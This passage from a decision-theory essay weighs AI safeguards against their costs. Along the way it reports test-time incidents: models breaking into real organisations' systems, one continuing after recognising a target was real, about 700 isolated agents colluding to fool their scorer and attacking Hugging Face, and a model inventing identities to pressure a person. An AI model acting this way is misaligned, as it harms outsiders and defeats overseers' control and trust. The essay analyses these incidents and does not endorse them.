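| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.3 points | 21.4% |

Seven tasks became impossible for any agent because they required something the rules forbade. Removing administrator privileges alone accounted for 15.3 of the 18 points that GPT-5.6 Luna lost. The exact figures are uncertain, since each agent tried each task only three times, and Grok 4.5 did slightly better under the strictest rules than under milder ones. Davidovich and colleagues also found that faulty grading slightly exaggerated the losses. But chance is unlikely to have made all twelve agents worse on both measures.

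More selective restrictions interfere less with an agent's work. *SkillGuard* (2026) tests permission checks on "skills", packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. The checks reduced success on harmless tasks by 6.5% overall but made no difference for two of the three agents. In *SkillScope* (2026), agents could still complete all 249 test tasks after losing privileges they didn't need, though applying the restrictions required extra processing.

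### The cost of delay

A developer can also hold a system back until it is safer. In the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company waited longer to resume larger training runs for future versions of its Astra model, and restarted a major one on 28 August. It also slowed the release of Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

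OpenAI says its stricter security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimate the company spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. That figure excludes the losses from the pause, including whatever people would have gained from having the new models sooner.

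Another interruption in 2026 may have prevented very little harm. On 12 June the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and a related model, after researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic investigated and found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is correct, users lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks to stop attackers from finding vulnerabilities they could already find with weaker models.

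The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delaying much more powerful systems could cost a great many lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could find ways to prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without it. With it, their risk of dying in any year would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

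(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This model compares launching at once with never launching. In a fuller model, Bostrom lets the risk x fall over time as researchers make the technology safer, while people continue to die of other causes. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research goes very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Someone with a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, facing a 20% risk at launch, gains from another year's delay only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points.

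These results depend heavily on counting only people alive now. If future generations count too, extinction would be a vastly greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today, and much longer delays could be worthwhile. Bostrom warns in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he omits important factors that a complete answer would have to include. Someone who rejects the 97% limit can still accept that delaying a harmless and useful system has a downside. Bengio's suggestion that a cure for cancer might come "a bit later" leaves out the patients who would die in the meantime.

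OpenAI's pause would lead to 2.4 million deaths (170,000 a day for fourteen days) only if it postponed such cures by two weeks, which is unlikely if other companies carried on working.

### Whose utilities fill the table

A decision table contains one set of utilities, but the burdens and benefits of a safeguard fall on different people. The developer pays for a classifier's computing power, and a biologist whose questions it blocks loses access to the model. People who have never used the model benefit if the classifier stops an attack. The safeguard may dominate in a table of their utilities but not in one for the developer or the biologist.

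A safeguard can cost a company more than it costs society. If a company delays a product and its customers move to a rival, the rival gains the revenue the company loses, so for society the loss is largely a transfer. Computing power spent on monitoring, however, is a cost to society too, because nobody else can use it.

Competition can make firms skip a safeguard that all of them want. Suppose two firms each decide whether to apply such a safeguard. In the table, the first number in each cell is Firm A's utility and the second is Firm B's.

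| | B safeguards | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B safeguards, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by safeguarding. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by safeguarding. Skipping therefore strictly dominates safeguarding for A, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both firms skip and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both safeguarded. Each firm would also skip under maximin or minimax regret. Superdominance supports neither act, because the worst outcome of skipping is 1 and the best outcome of safeguarding is 3.

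This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* applies the term to AI companies, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Such firms have reason to want a rule that binds them all. With a fine of 2 for skipping, A would get 2 by skipping and 3 by safeguarding if B safeguards, and −1 by skipping and 0 by safeguarding if B skips, so safeguarding would strictly dominate. A firm might also safeguard without a fine if it expected its rival to copy it. If B copies A's choice with probability q and otherwise does the opposite, safeguarding is worth 3q to A and skipping is worth 4 − 3q, so A does better to safeguard when q is above two thirds.

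Whether real firms face this dilemma depends partly on how likely an accident is. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race to develop a dominant AI system, in which developers who ignore safety work s times as fast but may suffer a disaster, with probability p. When the race is short, everyone does better on average if all of them are careful, provided that

p > 1 − 1/s

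But developers in the model settle on being careful only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

This condition is stricter because a reckless developer racing against a careful one wins the whole prize instead of sharing it. If recklessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, they face a dilemma when the probability of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above that range they take precautions without being told to, and below it they are collectively better off taking risks. Han and colleagues had no data on actual races, so these percentages are not estimates for the AI industry. The model does show that a regulator needs some idea of the probability of disaster before trying to correct a dilemma between firms.

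Anthropic's policy on pausing looks like an example of the two-firm game. The company had made a conditional commitment, of the kind discussed earlier, to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back this promise in February 2026. According to Axios, the company explained its decision by considering what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place. That developer would be like the firm that safeguards alone and gets 0.

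However, OpenAI paused some of its training a few months later. One explanation is that a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended one. Another is that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that skipping safeguards could harm OpenAI too, so it may no longer have valued skipping them at 4. Either way, the game's utilities can change. Both companies also seem to want everyone to use safeguards, since Axios reports that in July they supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown in risky advances.

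### Side benefits, trivial costs and compensation

A defender of the dominance argument can point to benefits that the safeguard brings even when the system is harmless, much as Pascal pointed to the benefits of piety in this life. Anthropic's automatic classifier seems to be a good modern example, because it saves programmers time and appears to make them safer. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

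The classifier looks better than human approval in both states, but that doesn't make it better than having no checks at all, which is how many users work, because it uses some extra computing power on every action. It also doesn't dominate human approval if each command counts as a separate state. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, but the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. Choosing the classifier is still sensible because the first number is much larger, but that argument relies on frequencies rather than dominance.

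A second possible reply is that some drawbacks of safeguards are too small to count. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That rise, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant, so it could have occurred by chance. But it could also be real, in which case there would be 3,800 extra refusals in every million harmless queries.

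The defender could acknowledge the cost and still ignore it by adopting a rule of near-dominance. For instance, a developer could apply any safeguard that costs at most 1 unit when the system is harmless and prevents at least 80 units of harm when it is dangerous. Somebody has to decide which costs count as trivial under such a rule. A developer who always follows this one also acts as though the probability of danger is at least 1/81, or about 1.2%, because that is the break-even probability for a safeguard that costs exactly 1 unit and prevents exactly 80.

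The developer can reduce this implicit probability by lowering the limit on cost or raising the minimum harm prevented. It reaches zero only when the limit on cost is zero, which makes the rule ordinary weak dominance. Someone could avoid the implicit probability by following the rule even when the probability of danger is one in a billion. But they would then have to adopt a low-cost safeguard against every describable disaster, including the exploding pocket calculator, unless they first excluded unrealistic threats, as Gardiner does.

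The people who lose from a safeguard can also be compensated. If the public pays the developer in Table 3 for the 10 units it loses by monitoring a harmless system, the developer does as well by monitoring as by releasing, so monitoring weakly dominates for the developer. But the loss has only moved to the public, which is now 10 units worse off. Whether the payment is good insurance for the public depends on how likely the danger is. Anthropic made a small payment of this kind when it stopped charging many Claude Code users for the computing its classifier needs and paid for it itself.

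Compensation works better for losses caused by competition. In the two-firm game, suppose a firm that skips safeguards while its rival uses them has to pay the rival 2 units.

| | B safeguards | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguards | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A skips | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Safeguarding now strictly dominates skipping for both firms, so they both safeguard and neither has to pay. But somebody has to be able to enforce the payment, which would be hard if the firms were in rival countries such as the United States and China.

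In Bostrom's model, some people die while a harmless system is delayed, and no payment can compensate them. Anyone justifying the delay to their families has to argue that the danger seemed likely enough to be worth avoiding.

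## How a safeguard can make some outcomes worse

In Bostrom's model, people die gradually while waiting for a technology that could have saved them. Holding a technology back could also lead to a single disaster as bad as the one its opponents fear. If a safeguard leads to disaster in even one state where going without it does not, the safeguard cannot weakly dominate, and so cannot superdominate.

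### Disasters that follow from holding back

Leben begins with a 2008 lawsuit in which the German chemist Otto Rossler claimed that switching on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none called it impossible. Leben counts a catastrophe only if it is plausible, so that such remote possibilities don't stop every experiment.

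In his view, extinction caused by AI and extinction for lack of it both pass this test. He illustrates the second with Isaac Asimov's story *The Last Question* (1956), in which AI has helped people to spread across the universe. His reasoning leads to this table:

| | AI would destroy humanity | Humanity would perish without AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build AI | −∞ | Large finite gains | Large finite gains |
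| Do not build AI | Status quo | −∞ | Status quo |

The arithmetic does not support Leben's claim that the two infinite losses cancel out and leave finite gains, such as an end to poverty and disease, to decide the matter. Let p be the probability that AI would destroy humanity, q the probability that humanity would perish without it, and g the finite gain from AI. If the status quo is worth 0, then

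EU(build) = p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × g = −∞

EU(do not build) = q × (−∞) + (1 − q) × 0 = −∞

Both acts have an expected value of minus infinity whenever p and q are above zero. Adding a finite gain doesn't change that value, so the end of poverty makes no difference to the comparison. Subtracting one infinite loss from the other doesn't help either, because the difference is undefined. Leben's own premise that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain has the same effect, since it means the gains can't settle a choice between two acts that both carry such a chance.

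The comparison is clearer with large finite numbers. Suppose the end of humanity is worth −1,000,000 and the gains from AI are worth 1,000. If p is 3% and q is 2%, the expected utility is about −29,000 for building and −20,000 for not building, so people should not build. If the two probabilities are swapped, they should. The gains change the decision only when p and q are within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other. This is hard to see from Leben's threshold, because it treats a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance as equally plausible.

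Someone without probabilities might try leximin, which compares the options' worst outcomes and, if those tie, their next worst. Leximin favours building AI, as Leben wanted, because the worst outcomes tie and building's other outcomes are better than the status quo. But if the table had separate columns for two ways AI could destroy humanity, building would have two infinite losses and not building would have one, so leximin would favour not building.

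Leben's argument resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal, an early version of which is Diderot's remark about the imam. Pascal's decision table includes only one God, who rewards belief. If there might instead be a god who punishes that belief, wagering for Pascal's God can also end in infinite loss. Leben lists this among the objections to Pascal that he finds "extremely effective". He answers the case against AI in the same way, by adding a possible state of the world in which the cautious act is the fatal one.

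The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "ecumenical" defence of Pascal's wager, which holds that even with several possible gods, a person might still have to believe in one of them. It also gives two responses to this defence. Infinite rewards might come from something indifferent to belief, such as a supreme pleasure machine, or a "perverse master" might punish those who wager for him and reward those who don't. Philosophers still disagree about how strong the many gods objection is. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, thinks that its most ambitious version fails but that a more modest one defeats the wager, while Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal’s Wager*, consider it a "formal, but not substantive" problem.

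A defender of safeguards can't dismiss Leben's second catastrophe as easily as Pascal's defenders can dismiss the perverse master. Nobody has any evidence of a perverse master, but pandemics and asteroids exist, and a capable AI might help people to survive one. In Table 1, it takes only one such state to remove the dominance:

| | Harmless | Dangerous | Harmless and urgently needed |
|---|---|---|---|
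| Contain | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Release | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The essay *Final paper for PHIL321* quotes a stronger claim by the philosopher Neil Manson, who wrote in 2002 that a catastrophic threat cannot compel anyone to adopt a remedy unless they know that the remedy won't also lead to catastrophe. That standard seems too strict, because nobody knows this about any remedy for a large danger, or about doing nothing.

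A better answer to Leben is that he compares building AI with never building it, while most safeguards only restrict or postpone it. People who wait can still build AI when they need it, whereas building a dangerous one may be irreversible. Waiting leads to disaster only if a threat that only AI could avert arrives during the wait. If such a threat arises once in 10,000 years on average, a ten-year delay has about a 0.1% chance of proving fatal, and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

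This answer works well against the heat death of the universe, the threat in Asimov's story, but it is weaker against a war or an engineered disease that could come in any year. Leben mentions the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons had kept the peace between large states since 1945. If Waltz was right, a world without those weapons might have had a catastrophic war very soon. Leben does not defend the claim, but he thinks opponents of nuclear weapons have to consider it. Whether or not Waltz was right, the argument for waiting depends on how often such threats arrive, so it is no longer an argument from dominance.

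### Tests that harmed outsiders

Leben's second catastrophe is hypothetical, but safety measures have already harmed people who had no part in them. Before releasing a model, developers often test how well it can attack computers, usually by asking it to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such tests.

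The test machines were supposed to be offline, and the instructions told the models that they were. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left them connected to the internet. The models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data and continued even after recognising that the system was real. Another model suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was not. The newest of the three models broke into its target but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

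Such incidents were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But developers run so many tests that a rare failure is likely to happen eventually. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-in.

The attack on Hugging Face also came out of a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the program that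 scored their work. About 700 joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the details are less trustworthy than the broad account.

Other developers had similar accidents. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that a Google model broke into three companies during a test in May and that a Meta model broke into one. It also describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving harmful software. According to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026), India's cybersecurity agency reported in October that models under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations. The agency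 did not name the developers or the organisations, so the developers may already have disclosed some of these cases.

The tests did harm partly because the developers trusted the containment. They removed some of the public versions' protections to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those protections would have blocked what its models did. If so, a contained test of a model can do more harm than ordinary public use of it.

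Suppose a developer can either test a system without its usual protections or release it untested with monitoring. The test always shows whether the system is dangerous, and if it is, the developer halts it. If a dangerous system gets out during the test, it does 30 units of harm.

| | Harmless | Dangerous, test stays sealed | Dangerous, test leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then decide | 100 | 0 | −30 |
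| Release with monitoring | 100 | −20 | −20 |

Testing a dangerous system gains 20 units of utility if the test contains the system but loses 10 if the system escapes, so testing does not dominate. The case for testing is still strong, because it has the higher expected utility unless more than two thirds of dangerous systems would escape.

Anthropic replies that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the fault lay more in how people ran the tests than in what the models were trying to do. Checking the connections in advance and watching the tests as they ran might have prevented the incidents. Careful work can make the third column very improbable, which is a good reason to keep testing. But it doesn't restore dominance, because developers have to choose between safeguards as fallible people will actually run them.

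Failures during tests can also prevent worse ones later. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". Anthropic began its own review only after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Within two days, it had found all three of its incidents, the earliest from April. Without the attack, Anthropic might have kept using the same faulty environment with more capable models.

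### Harm to the system itself

Containment might also harm the system inside it. Nobody knows whether any AI system has moral standing, which would mean that what happens to it matters for its own sake. If one did, people might wrong it by isolating it, interrupting it or keeping it under constant observation. Suppose that containing such a system does it 5 units of harm. Each state in Table 1 then divides into two:

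| | Harmless, no standing | Harmless, standing | Dangerous, no standing | Dangerous, standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Release | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

Containing no longer dominates, because releasing is better if the system is harmless and has moral standing. Suppose the probability of standing is s and does not depend on whether the system is dangerous. The expected utility is then −5s for containing and −100p for releasing, so containing is better when p, the probability of danger, is above s/20. If there is a 20% chance that the system has standing, containing is better when the probability of danger is above 1%.

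A developer could answer that moral standing doesn't make containment harmful. An AI system might have interests but no interest in reaching the internet, and release could be worse for it if strangers mistreated it. The developer could also make containment milder, such as by saving a copy of the system instead of deleting it. These points are sensible, but they are about what is likely. A developer who argues that nobody can rule out danger has to accept that, for now, this also applies to the possibility of containment harming the system.

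### When the safeguard changes the odds

A safeguard that harms nobody can still be the worse choice if it makes danger more likely. Suppose that customers trust a monitored system more and use it for more sensitive work, so that monitoring in Table 2 raises the probability of danger from 10% to 20%. Then

EU(monitor) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−20) = 76

EU(release) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80

Releasing is better, although monitoring weakly dominates it. If the probability of danger had stayed at 10%, monitoring would have been worth 88. More generally, if the probability of danger is p with release and q with monitoring, monitoring is better as long as q is less than 5p/3, which means it raises the probability of danger by less than two thirds.

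The developer can avoid the problem by describing the states so that the acts don't affect them. In one such state, the system would be dangerous only if monitored, perhaps because a hospital or a power company wouldn't rely on it without monitoring.

| | Harmless either way | Dangerous either way | Dangerous only if monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 100 | −20 | −20 |
| Release | 100 | −100 | 100 |

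If these states have probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the expected utilities are again 76 and 80. But monitoring no longer dominates, because it is worse by 120 in the last column. Monitoring dominated in Table 2 only because that table left out the possibility that monitoring creates the danger.

A correlation can easily look like this kind of effect. If developers mainly monitor the systems they already suspect, monitored systems will do harm more often than others, just as people in hospital are sicker than people outside it, but the monitoring won't have caused the difference. A developer deciding whether to monitor a system should use different probabilities in the two rows only if monitoring would change how that system behaves or how people use it.

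The problem does not arise in Table 1, because no outcome of containing is worse than any outcome of releasing. But this depends on perfect containment. Suppose a contained but dangerous system did 1 unit of harm. Containing would then be worth −q and releasing −100p, so containing would be worse if it made danger more than a hundred times as likely. An effect that large is hard to imagine unless the danger was extremely improbable to begin with, so the problem is still unlikely to arise when containment is nearly perfect.

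### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could make an eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and help her to climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Since a fall from four feet might break a few bones and a fall from much higher would kill her, it would be wrong to give her the chalk. They think safety measures for AI may work in the same way, by preventing early failures and so letting the system become more powerful before it finally fails. Their argument has four premises:

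1. A serious failure of AI is certain to happen. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with the safety measures than without them.
4. If people expect an act to make things go worse, they should not do it.

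It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very hard to believe. They don't extend the argument to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, because those precautions don't make scalpels or burglars more dangerous over time.

In a simpler version of the argument, the safeguard is certain to delay the first failure, and a later failure is certain to be worse. Going without the safeguard then strictly dominates using it. Anyone who defends safeguards by dominance therefore has to reject one of these assumptions, because otherwise the same rule would favor going without the safeguard.

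A numerical model shows how the argument works. Suppose that a failure in the first year would do 100 units of harm, that the harm from a first failure grows by 20% for each year it is delayed, and that the chance of a failure in any year, if none has happened yet, is h. The expected harm is

100h / (1 − 1.2(1 − h))

as long as h is above one sixth. If h is 50%, the first failure comes in the second year on average and the expected harm is 125. If a safeguard halves h to 25%, the first failure comes in the fourth year on average and the expected harm rises to 250. Halving the annual risk has doubled the harm.

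Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. An optimist denies that failure is certain. Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, though in the model it is not enough merely to make failures less frequent. If the annual risk starts at 25% and halves every year, for example, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 42%, and the expected harm falls to about 50.

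They doubt that safety can improve so quickly. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and machines, which limits how reliable it can become. Near-perfect safety also requires fine control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. A developer might use AI to improve safety, but the same abilities could do harm, and even a brief period in which harmful uses outpaced safety improvements could be disastrous.

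The limit on reliability is the most troublesome of these objections for an optimist. If the annual risk can never fall below 1%, a failure is certain eventually. But at 1% a year, the chance of a failure within thirty years is only 26%, and during those years people could improve the technology or give it up. The argument depends on nobody being able to end the climb, which is a strong assumption for AI.

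Mitigation means reducing the harm that a failure does. In the model, a safeguard that halved both the annual risk and the harm would leave the expected harm at 125. Cappelen and colleagues worry that mitigation faces the same limits as prevention, since some damage is irreversible, and that it may delay failures and so make them larger. However, they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could climb more safely and grab one as she fell. Monitoring in Table 2 is more like a handle than chalk, because it reduces the harm a dangerous system does from 100 to 20.

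A holist considers more than the first failure, including the large benefits that the years before it may bring. When the annual risk falls from 50% to 25%, the expected number of years without a failure rises from one to three. The two extra years outweigh the additional 125 units of expected harm if each is worth more than 62.5 units. Cappelen and colleagues call this calculation speculative because a powerful AI could do terrible things as well as good ones. That is true, but their second premise is also a forecast about powerful AI and is no easier to check.

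People might also learn from a failure, and a holist may say they would learn more from the more serious failure that safeguards lead to. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies again to the next climb. The incidents of 2026 suggest that people can also learn from much smaller accidents. None came close to killing 10,000 people, so they don't count as failures under the suggested definition, but they led companies to pause training and tighten their controls.

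The last kind of holist believes that disaster is coming whatever anyone does. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because the terrorist then starts with the town, but it is plainly the right thing to do. They agree that this undermines their argument in such cases. But they add that preventing small disasters could bring the final one sooner, because an AI that seems safe attracts funding and develops faster. Monitoring could also raise the probability of danger in Table 2 in this way.

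If the worst that AI can do is kill everyone, then once it is powerful enough to do that, delaying the failure can't make it worse, and the delay gives people more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument would no longer apply once AI reached such a limit, but they suggest that there may be no limit to how bad a failure can be, since an AI could torture people forever instead of killing them. A defender of safeguards could reasonably think such outcomes too improbable to outweigh several more years of life for everyone.

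The argument is also strongest against safeguards that keep a system running while it grows more powerful, such as monitoring that catches only small failures. A halt is more like bringing the climber down while she is still four feet up. Cappelen and colleagues mention banning some kinds of AI research and restricting hardware as policies that might follow if they are right.

### States missing from the table

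All of these problems can arise when a decision table has no column for them. Missing columns matter more for dominance than for most other decision rules. Leaving out a state with a probability of one in a million changes expected utility very little unless the stakes are enormous, but it can change whether an act dominates.

Dominitz and Manski observe that someone whose list of states is too short will wrongly classify some acts as dominated, while someone whose list is too long will wrongly classify some as undominated. The first part follows from the definition. For monitoring to dominate release, it must be at least as good in every state, so each state on the list is another chance for it to fail. Suppose Table 2 omitted a state in which criminals use the monitoring system to steal private data:

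| | Harmless | Dangerous | Monitoring exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 100 | −20 | 50 |
| Release | 100 | −100 | 100 |

Without the last column, the developer would reject release as dominated and would find no reason in the table to check the monitoring system for weaknesses. Adding states to the list can create dominance only between acts that tied in every state already listed, as happened with the calculator that might explode if left on a desk.

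Superdominance is even more sensitive to omissions. Suppose the developer adds a state to Table 1 in which an earthquake does 50 units of damage whether or not the system is contained. Containing still weakly dominates releasing, because the two acts tie in the new state. But it no longer superdominates, because its worst outcome is now −50 and the best outcome of releasing is still 0. The developer can leave the earthquake out of the table because containing a computer program does not affect earthquakes, but doing this safely requires knowing which events the safeguard could affect. Superdominance still holds when a safeguard changes the odds, but the developer can rely on it only after identifying every outcome that matters.

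A list of states that is too short reflects what Manski calls "incredible certitude", or strong belief without a credible basis. He and Dominitz also cite his law of decreasing credibility, under which conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. For example, a developer can nearly always make a safeguard dominate by assuming that enough states cannot occur, but the result is only as credible as those assumptions.

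A realistic list of states is hard to draw up for advanced AI. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with medicine, where regulators usually know what to look for. A new drug may damage the liver more often than expected, but doctors already know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how much harm it does, so they only have to find out how common it is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that many possible harms from advanced AI have never happened and nobody has thought of some of them, so analysts can't assign probabilities to them or even list them.

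With AI, the list of possible states may itself be incomplete, whereas decision under uncertainty takes that list as given. Carpenter and colleagues give several reasons for this. Users find applications that developers didn't foresee, systems interact with one another in complex settings, and a highly capable system may find ways of reaching its goals that no human tester would think of. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

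The accidental break-ins of 2026 illustrate this. Anthropic acknowledges that a test with only fictional targets looked low-risk. Researchers had worried for years that an AI might escape from a test environment, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were connected to the internet. A table that either company drew up that spring would probably have had no column for a test connected by mistake.

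Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy they call dark speculation. One team writes detailed stories about possible catastrophes, and a separate group with insurance experience estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The teams then repeat the process with new stories. The idea comes from a federal programme that requires American insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack, described down to the street corner and wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues model every event as unimagined, imagined or observed, and each round of stories moves some events from unimagined to imagined. They also expect the method to reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague worry may seem much less likely once somebody has to specify each step.

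This should lead to better tables, and the insurers' estimates would help developers who are willing to use probabilities, but it cannot show that a table is complete. The model also assumes that people remember every imagined event and record it in enough detail to use later, which few organisations manage. And a team that is good at imagining catastrophes caused by AI may give much less thought to catastrophes caused by safeguards. A developer relying on its list would then underestimate how many ways containment and monitoring can go wrong.

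The developer could add a final column headed "anything else", but would have to list the outcomes each option could have there. If containing and releasing could each lead to any outcome, neither can dominate the other in any table with this column. A defender of containment might answer that a system with less access to the world has fewer ways to affect it, so containment is likely to make unforeseen outcomes milder. That seems right for most systems, and it may be the best reason for caution about dangers that nobody has thought of. But it is a judgement about what is likely, and a system that people urgently needed would be an exception.
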